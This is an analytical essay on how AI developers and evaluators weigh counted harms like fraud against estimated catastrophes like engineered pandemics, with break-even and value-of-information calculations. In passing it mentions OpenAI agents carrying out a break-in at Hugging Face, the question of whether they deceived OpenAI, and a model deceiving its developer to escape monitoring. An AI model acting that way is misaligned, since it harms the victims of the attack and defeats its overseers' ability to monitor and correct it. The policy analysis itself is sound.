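Their example of an unprecedented failure is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after nine successful launches. Engineers had neglected safety warnings, partly because of that record. Nine successes can reassure people far more than they should, since they are compatible at the 95% level with a failure rate as high as 28% per launch. The warnings were also evidence, though they were not counts of past explosions. Laboratory trials and successful exploits are similar warnings for AI, and a policy based only on counts of past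 harms would leave them out.

Casper and colleagues also compare calls for more evidence with the tobacco industry's campaign to delay regulation in the 1960s. This comparison is less convincing, because people were already dying of lung cancer and the industry disputed the cause. Damage to the ozone layer is a better parallel to an engineered pandemic, because scientists predicted it before anyone detected it, and the prediction led them to look for it. However, they could check their prediction by measuring ozone levels, and nobody can check an estimate of pandemic risk so directly.

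A useful distinction is between substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation, which limits how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Weak evidence of harm can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is also a reason to require labels now.

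This makes the disagreement smaller than it first appears. Casper and colleagues criticise, among others, an article in which Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers ask for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. A duty to register a model or report an incident hardly fits that description. Casper and colleagues also note that five of the 17 had unlisted ties to companies that regulation might affect. That complaint about disclosure is fair, but it doesn't show that the article's argument is wrong.

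Casper and colleagues propose 15 process measures, including model registration, outside risk assessments and protection for whistleblowers. Incident reports and reports on how people use a model after release would help most with amplified harms, because they could supply missing counts. Casper and colleagues reviewed seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that only the European Union had enacted requirements for both kinds of report. Bengio and colleagues write that California has since introduced rules on incident reporting. If such rules cover only serious incidents, they will miss harms that consist of many small cases, such as romance scams.

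Casper and colleagues say process rules cost developers far less than substantive ones. Registration is cheap, but an outside assessment may be expensive. The laboratory trial with 153 novices cost $1.9 million, which a large developer could easily pay but a small one might not be able to. Casper and colleagues reply that the major developers have already promised to do much of this work, but that doesn't address the cost to smaller ones.

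Bengio and colleagues call the problem an "evidence dilemma", in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed if they wait. They don't recommend a way out. Their choice of topics illustrates the change in attention, since the 2026 edition of their report concentrates on risks at the frontier of AI's capabilities and leaves out bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, which the 2025 edition covered. They explain that careful analysis is most valuable where uncertainty is high, and that a United Nations panel will deal with broader concerns. This division of labour makes sense as long as someone does study the broader concerns. They kept a section on scams and other AI-enabled crime, and found that systematic data on how common and severe these harms are remain limited.

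### Easy tests within speculative domains

Evaluators could also favour speculative harms and convenient measurements at once, by choosing a domain because it is frightening and then testing whatever is easiest within it. Shoemaker (2025), in *Sandpaper Socks*, makes this criticism of tests for chemical and biological weapons. An attacker has to avoid the police, choose a target and get the weapon there, and a test of scientific skill covers none of this. A group might also prefer a less lethal agent that is easier to hide, so evaluators who test only for the deadliest one could study a plan that no attacker would follow.

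Shoemaker's criticism is sound, though she has a commercial interest in it because she works for Frontier Design, which runs such evaluations and sometimes pairs scientists with counterterrorism specialists or science-fiction writers. Suppose an attacker has a 20% chance of getting the science right, a 10% chance of doing the laboratory work and a 5% chance of escaping detection and using the weapon. The plan then has a 0.1% chance of success. If AI raises the first chance to 60%, the total rises to 0.3%, and a test of scientific knowledge would detect the whole change. But if AI also raises the laboratory chance to 15% and the last one to 10%, the total reaches 0.9%. Evaluators who tested only the science would then report a threefold increase when the real increase is ninefold.

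Knowledge tests could also exaggerate the danger. If the attacker couldn't do the laboratory work even with AI, the improvement in knowledge would make no difference. Because the error can go in either direction, no fixed adjustment can correct it.

Tests of a model's own behaviour have a similar weakness. *The Streetlight Effect in AI Safety Assessments*, a philosophy talk, criticises evaluators who ask a language model what it would do in an imagined situation. An agent built on the same model receives different inputs and can take real actions, so it may behave differently from what the model's answers suggest. The talk's abstract reports no experiment measuring this mismatch, but the break-in at Hugging Face is a reason to take the argument seriously, because OpenAI discovered that behaviour when its agents carried out the attack, and a questionnaire might well have missed it.

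Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The training made the models 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores stayed about the same, so an evaluator who relied on those benchmarks would have missed the change.

Evaluators use easy tests partly for convenience and partly because the alternatives are dangerous and slow. Some have also gone well beyond exams. Active Site ran a laboratory trial, and Anthropic ran a planning experiment that covered part of the logistics.

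The Universe of Disco's *Looking under the lamppost* (2023) gives a sensible rule for such cases. Searching under the lamp is a waste of time if you know you lost your wallet in the dark alley, but it's the right place to start if you don't know where you lost it, as long as you are prepared to move on. By that rule, a virology exam is a good first test, but once models outscore experts on it, evaluators have to fund harder work or admit that they don't know.

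Evaluators also have to monitor systems after release. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, in Issues in Science and Technology, cites a report by NIST, the US standards agency, which found that this monitoring remains underdeveloped and gets far fewer resources than testing before release. This may partly explain why fraud is neglected, even if evaluators have no preference for speculative harms. A scam's success depends on victims, banks and the number of attempts, and evaluators can observe most of these only after release. A company that puts most of its money into tests before release will therefore learn more about exploits and virology than about fraud, even if it worries about all three equally.

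### Explanations other than bias

Frameworks probably leave out fraud mainly because its harms aren't severe enough. Even if AI had caused all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025, they would have fallen far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars that count as severe harm in OpenAI's framework. A company that wants to prevent catastrophes can reasonably leave scams to banks, police and its own misuse team.

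But severity doesn't fully explain which harms developers track. The 272 experts described earlier put the chance of catastrophe from power centralisation at 18%, close to the 21% for weapons and cyberattacks, yet none of the 12 frameworks lists it. Ease of testing may influence which of the most severe harms are listed, since testers can't tell from examining a model whether a government or company will use it to gather too much power. Developers may also consider power centralisation a matter for legislators, or prefer not to name themselves as a possible danger.

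Regulation could have made the 12 companies' lists similar even if the companies did not judge the risks independently. Governments at the 2023 Bletchley Park summit named misuse, loss of control and cybersecurity as risks of frontier AI, and all 12 companies later signed the same safety commitments. Agreement among 11 of them about biology is therefore weaker evidence than 11 independent assessments would be. If regulation is the main influence, the lists should change soon after the law does, and the lists of companies under different laws should diverge.

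Developers' expertise is a better explanation for their testing of cybersecurity risks than of biological ones. Software companies employ many people who can judge an exploit, but they have had to hire outsiders to grade plans for biological weapons. They could hire fraud investigators in the same way. Customers may influence what developers test more than staff expertise does. Cohere, which sells mainly to businesses, lists discriminatory outcomes and insecure code, both of which could get its customers into trouble.

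Publicity is a weaker explanation. A warning about an engineered pandemic gets more attention than a study of invoice scams, and it implies that a company's model is powerful. But "nudify" apps and chatbots that encourage violence have had plenty of press coverage and are still uncommon in the frameworks. Publicity may influence which results companies announce more than which tests they run. An auditor could check this by comparing a company's published evaluations with its internal list of evaluations.

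When biology exams stopped being informative, Anthropic moved on to planning exercises and expert teams, which cost more and gave less certain answers. This is evidence against a simple streetlight effect in the choice of domains, since developers who tested biology only because exams made it easy should have lost interest at that point. The streetlight effect fits the choice of tests within a domain better, because many more evaluators have rerun benchmarks than have paid for laboratory trials.

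A small scam experiment like the one suggested earlier could provide the opposite test. If developers neglect fraud because they have no good test for it, they should adopt the experiment once it is shown to work, but if they consider fraud too minor for a framework, they will leave even a free test unused. Developers could also publish how much money and staff time they spend on each domain, since a list of 12 frameworks doesn't show whether a domain takes up one afternoon or most of the budget.

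## Comparing counted harms with estimated ones

Anyone who divides a testing budget between fraud and engineered pandemics is implicitly comparing the two. The figures below are illustrative and are mainly useful for finding out which assumptions determine the result.

### A break-even probability

Suppose fraud costs $20 billion a year. (The fraud losses that Americans reported to the FBI in 2025 came to $17.7 billion.) If AI's attributable fraction is between 6.7% and 26.7%, as in the earlier worked examples, AI costs fraud victims $1.3 billion to $5.3 billion a year. Suppose also that some catastrophe would cost $10 trillion. The two harms have the same expected cost when

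Δp = (AI's share of fraud losses)/(cost of the catastrophe)

where Δp is what AI adds to the catastrophe's yearly probability. The break-even point is therefore 0.013 to 0.053 percentage points, or between one extra catastrophe every 7,500 years and one every 1,900 years. Someone who thinks AI adds more than this should rank the catastrophe first, and someone who thinks it adds less should rank fraud first.

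On the published estimates, the catastrophe at first appears to be the larger expected harm. In the GovAI model of epidemics started by a lone terrorist, Luca Righetti estimates that AI could raise the yearly probability from 0.15% to 1.0%, somewhat more than his reviewers' median estimates suggest. He equates the increase with 12,000 expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion. This increase of 0.85 percentage points is at least 16 times the break-even point.

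But Righetti's estimate assumes that AI has become a capable coach for both laboratory work and attack planning, and that nobody has added safeguards. Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI has reached that level, and safeguards remove nine-tenths of the added risk, about the reduction the Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected. The 0.85 points then shrink to 0.0085, and fraud becomes the larger harm. The model also assumes that, with AI's help, about one science or engineering graduate in 17 million would attempt to make a virus in a given year. No survey could check that rate, and if the rates for all groups were ten times too high, the result would be too.

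The fraud estimate is hardly firmer. The table gives the break-even point, in percentage points a year, for a wider range of assumptions.

| AI's yearly share of fraud losses | Catastrophe costs $1 trillion | $10 trillion | $100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.15 billion | 0.015 | 0.0015 | 0.00015 |
| $1.3 billion | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.0013 |
| $5.3 billion | 0.53 | 0.053 | 0.0053 |
| $40 billion | 4.0 | 0.40 | 0.040 |

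The top row counts only complaints that mention AI and assumes that AI makes a fraud 1.2 times as likely to succeed. The bottom row takes 26.7% of the $148.2 billion that the Consumer Federation of America estimated as the true cost of online crime. The columns roughly match Righetti's 90% range for deaths in one epidemic (100,000 to 10 million), using the value per death that his figures imply. The largest break-even point is more than 25,000 times the smallest, so two careful people could rank the harms in opposite orders without either making an arithmetic error.

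The dollar figures also aren't fully comparable. The $20 billion covers only American losses, while a pandemic would spread around the world. If fraud worldwide costs five times as much, the break-even range rises to between 0.067 and 0.27 points. Fraud also transfers money to someone else, whereas a pandemic destroys lives and output. On the other hand, total losses don't show how badly each victim is hurt. The FBI counted 12,444 people over 60 who each lost more than $100,000 in 2025, and many of them presumably have no working years left to earn it back.

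### Why the larger harm may not need the next test

Suppose everyone agreed that the catastrophe was worse. It still wouldn't follow that the next test should be about biology, because a test reduces harm only if somebody acts differently after seeing the result. *The Last Expectation* (2026), a paper on calculating the value of information, defines that value as the expected reduction in cost from learning something before making a decision:

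VoI = min_a E[C | a] − E_y[min_a E[C | a, y]]

Here C is the cost, a is the action and y is the test result. The first term is the expected cost of the best action without the test. The second is the expected cost when the decision-maker sees the result before choosing the best action, averaged over all possible results. If the same action is best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and the test has no value. *A Calculus of Discernment* (2026) summarises this by saying that value comes from changing decisions rather than from truth.

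A hypothetical developer could test a new model for help with scams or for help with pathogens. In each case, there is a 30% chance that the model helps attackers, and a safeguard would prevent all the resulting harm. Each test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly flags a harmless one 5% of the time.

| | Scams | Pathogens |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss if the model helps attackers | $200 million | $5 billion |
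| Yearly cost of the safeguard | $100 million | $200 million |
| Best choice without a test | No safeguard | Safeguard |
| Best choice after a reassuring result | No safeguard | Safeguard |
| Best choice after an alarming result | Safeguard | Safeguard |
| Value of the test | $20.5 million | Zero |

If the model is dangerous, it makes a $10 trillion pathogen catastrophe 0.05 percentage points more likely, which is an expected loss of $5 billion. Before any test, the chance that the model is dangerous is 30%, so the expected loss from pathogens is $1.5 billion, 25 times the $60 million from scams. A reassuring pathogen test would lower that chance to about 8%, but 8% of $5 billion is still more than the safeguard costs, so the developer would keep the safeguard. The scam test can change the developer's decision, so it should come first even though the expected loss from scams is much smaller.

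The pathogen test fails here because it misses too many dangerous models. If it detected 95% of them, a reassuring result would lower the chance that the model is dangerous to about 2%, the developer could drop the safeguard, and the test would be worth $61 million. This supports running larger trials, since the laboratory trial with 153 novices was too small for any reassuring result to justify dropping a safeguard in this example.

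The zero also depends on the developer having only two choices. Even the weaker test might be very useful if an alarming result could persuade the company to withhold the model altogether, or a government to require DNA screening. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) recommends designing evaluations around the decision they will inform, using cybersecurity as its example. This seems right, and it would help if evaluators wrote down beforehand which result would lead to which action. That could be hard for many capability tests. *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities* (2024) models such tests as giving a lower bound on what AI systems can do, so a low result is a poor reason to remove a safeguard.

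A result is also wasted if nobody has time to act on it. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) describes a company's AI deployment in which evaluators produced findings every fortnight, but engineers changed the live system only three times in five months. The paper suggests that the company lacked capacity for repairs more than it lacked information, though it notes that bundling changes together would produce the same pattern. A developer with a backlog of known jailbreaks may gain more by fixing them than by paying for another test of any kind.

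Murray and colleagues say that evaluators can use cyber-risk models to see where new benchmarks would reduce uncertainty the most. This is a sensible way to list candidate benchmarks, but the most uncertain estimate isn't always the one that matters for a decision. For example, if a safeguard is worth having whether there are 100 attackers or 10,000, the decision to install it doesn't require a count of attackers.

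### Rules for deciding under unequal evidence

The break-even comparison minimises expected loss. Its advantages are that it considers both probability and severity and applies the same standard to a romance scam and a pandemic. But the least certain number can determine the answer. Righetti's 90% range for expected deaths with AI's help runs from 1,200 to 305,000 a year, so the high end alone could justify spending the entire budget on biology. A planner who uses the median (14,000) instead may be ignoring a real danger.

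A precautionary rule gives priority to outcomes that nobody can undo. The best argument for it is that people can learn from a mistake only if they survive it with the means to correct it. A bank can refund a fraud victim and improve its checks, but nobody can recall a released pathogen. Anthropic roughly followed this rule when it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without having established that the model was dangerous. But the rule needs a minimum level of plausibility, or it would justify guarding against anything anyone can imagine. It can also support opposite actions. Withholding a model that finds software flaws keeps it from attackers, but it also keeps defenders from using it to find and repair those flaws, and an attack on a hospital may cause irreversible damage too.

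An evaluator could instead reserve a share of its budget for each kind of harm, say 60% for rare catastrophes, 30% for common harms and 10% for problems nobody has listed yet. This prevents one enormous, doubtful estimate from taking the whole budget. It also takes advantage of diminishing returns, since a company will probably learn more from its first good scam experiment than from its twentieth virology exam. But nothing in the evidence supports 60% over 40%. Fixed shares also fund weak tests in one category while good ones in another go unfunded, and teams will tend to defend the shares they receive.

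Developers mostly decide in advance which test results will trigger which safeguards. A company that commits early is less likely to find excuses when a profitable release is days away. However, Murray and colleagues object that these test results measure a capability, so nobody can tell how much the safeguard reduces the risk or whether the reduction is enough.

Timing is another difficulty. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that developers can't run evaluations constantly, so they set the trigger below the dangerous level, with a buffer sometimes measured in months of progress. The right buffer depends on the speed of progress. In November 2025, the AI Security Institute estimated that six months of progress made the cyber tasks that models could complete about 1.7 times as long. Three months later, it estimated 2.4 times, so a buffer based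 on the earlier figure would have been too small.

A developer can use different rules for different decisions. Triggers suit release decisions, where the pressure to make exceptions is greatest, and precaution is a good reason to set them lower for open-weight models. The value of information is a better guide to which tests to fund. Reserving a small share of the testing budget helps protect against errors in all of these calculations, particularly for harms that nobody has modelled.

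### Recording AI in crime reports

Better measurement could narrow the ranges that lead these rules to different conclusions. The FBI has already tried something like this for fraud. Help Net Security's *Cybercrime losses break the $20 billion mark* (2026) notes that the 2025 report was the first in the complaint centre's nearly 25-year history to include a section on AI. But whether the FBI tags a complaint as AI-related depends on what the victim notices, and only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mentioned AI.

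Police could record who concluded that AI was involved and on what evidence: the victim's suspicion, files from a seized computer, or confirmation from an AI provider. They could then investigate a random sample of cases instead of relying on people to mention AI. If investigators could determine whether AI was involved in each of 1,000 randomly chosen frauds and found it in 40%, the margin of error would be only about three percentage points.

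In some of the 1,000 fraud cases, investigators wouldn't be able to tell whether AI was used, because many offenders are abroad and police never identify them. If investigators reached a conclusion in only 300 cases, and found AI in 40% of those, the true share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 12% to 82%. The sample would still be a big improvement on the current tag, because it would show how much remains unknown. It wouldn't show how many of the frauds would have succeeded without AI.

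### Denominators and access to logs

Goldstein and Sastry's framework already includes establishing how often people misuse a system, which requires a denominator. The closest attempt is Anthropic's 30-day search for biological research linked to adversarial state institutions. For fraud, a developer could draw conversations at random and publish the share that involves scams. The sample would have to be large. If one conversation in 100,000 involved a scam, a million conversations would contain about ten, and could easily contain five or 18 by chance. Software would have to review most of the conversations, and people would check some of its decisions, including some conversations it had marked as harmless.

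In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposes that the law require large developers to publish a risk report every six months. The reports would cover capabilities, threats and safeguards in four areas: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and automated research. The proposal would not require rates of misuse or any reporting on fraud. Anthropic chose the four areas because the harm could be severe and hard to reverse. That is a defensible basis for emergency powers but a weaker reason to leave fraud out of a reporting duty, since publishing a few more totals would take little extra work.

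Outside evaluators would see the unredacted risk report, test the developer's most capable models and question the company. The list of what they would receive doesn't include users' conversations, so they might have to take the company's account of actual misuse on trust. For cyberattacks, Anthropic also proposes a threat-intelligence function that would combine developers' monitoring with government reports and data from teams responding to break-ins. This could connect what an attacker asked a model to do with what happened on the victim's network. Anthropic wants governments to encourage developers to keep data for a short time for this purpose.

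Keeping more conversations creates a privacy risk for millions of people who have done nothing wrong, but researchers wouldn't always need to read the conversations. They could submit a question, have the developer run it under an auditor's supervision and receive only totals. Interviewees in the study by Paskov and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for reports of sensitive uplift trials, with different amounts of detail for different readers. Three of the 16 trials discussed will probably never be published because of commercial or security concerns.

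### Repeated trials on current models

METR's proposal to run a large trial about every six months would address the problem of results going out of date. The 153-person trial cost about $12,400 per participant. At that rate, a trial with 350 people in each of two groups would cost about $8.7 million, and two a year would cost about $17 million. That is a lot for a university, but much less than the $61 million that a sufficiently sensitive test was worth in the example above. The figures in that example are invented, but judging by them, cost alone seems a poor reason for a large developer to refuse to run the trials.

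Results from successive trials would be hard to compare, because each new group of participants would have more experience of AI than the last. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees suggest that research groups should share a library of standard tasks and that developers should keep fixed versions of their models available. With fixed versions, researchers could give one group the old model and another the new one in the same month, which would separate improvements in the model from improvements in its users. However, models may learn the shared tasks from published material, and some tasks are too dangerous to publish.

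One interviewee also pointed out that companies often release products in phases, giving researchers a natural experiment at little extra cost. If a developer opened a model to some countries a month before others for reasons unrelated to crime, researchers could compare scams in the two groups. Because scammers work across borders, it would be better to group scams by the offenders' location than by the victims', but police often don't know where the offenders are. A phased release would produce no outcomes to compare for pandemics.

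Some of the uncertainty in biology would remain no matter how many trials were run. Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that uncertain biological data, differences between environments and the role of tacit knowledge make uplift hard to quantify and credible baselines hard to set. Two trials with the same tasks could therefore produce different results for reasons unrelated to AI.

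### Near misses

SecureBio ranks near misses as highly as actual incidents, and aviation has long collected reports of them. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous mistakes confidentially to a NASA programme, with some protection from penalties. Accidents are too rare to reveal most hazards, but pilots' mistakes are far more common.

Anthropic's framework would require developers to report critical safety incidents to a government agency within 15 days. Some of these incidents could happen without anyone being hurt, such as the theft of a model's parameters or a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring. But if a filter stopped a user halfway through planning a biological attack, that wouldn't count, because no harm followed. The break-in at Hugging Face might not count either, unless investigators found that the agents had deliberately deceived OpenAI. A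 list of near misses should include both the blocked attack and the break-in.

Recording near misses would give evaluators something to count for harms that have not yet been observed. If developers recorded 20 serious attempts a year to get help with a pathogen, and one such attempt in 1,000 would have led to an epidemic, the expected rate would be 0.02 epidemics a year. Developers could count the attempts, at least on hosted models, and track whether they were increasing. Experts would still have to estimate the one-in-1,000 probability, and a rise in reports might mean only that companies had become more willing to make them.
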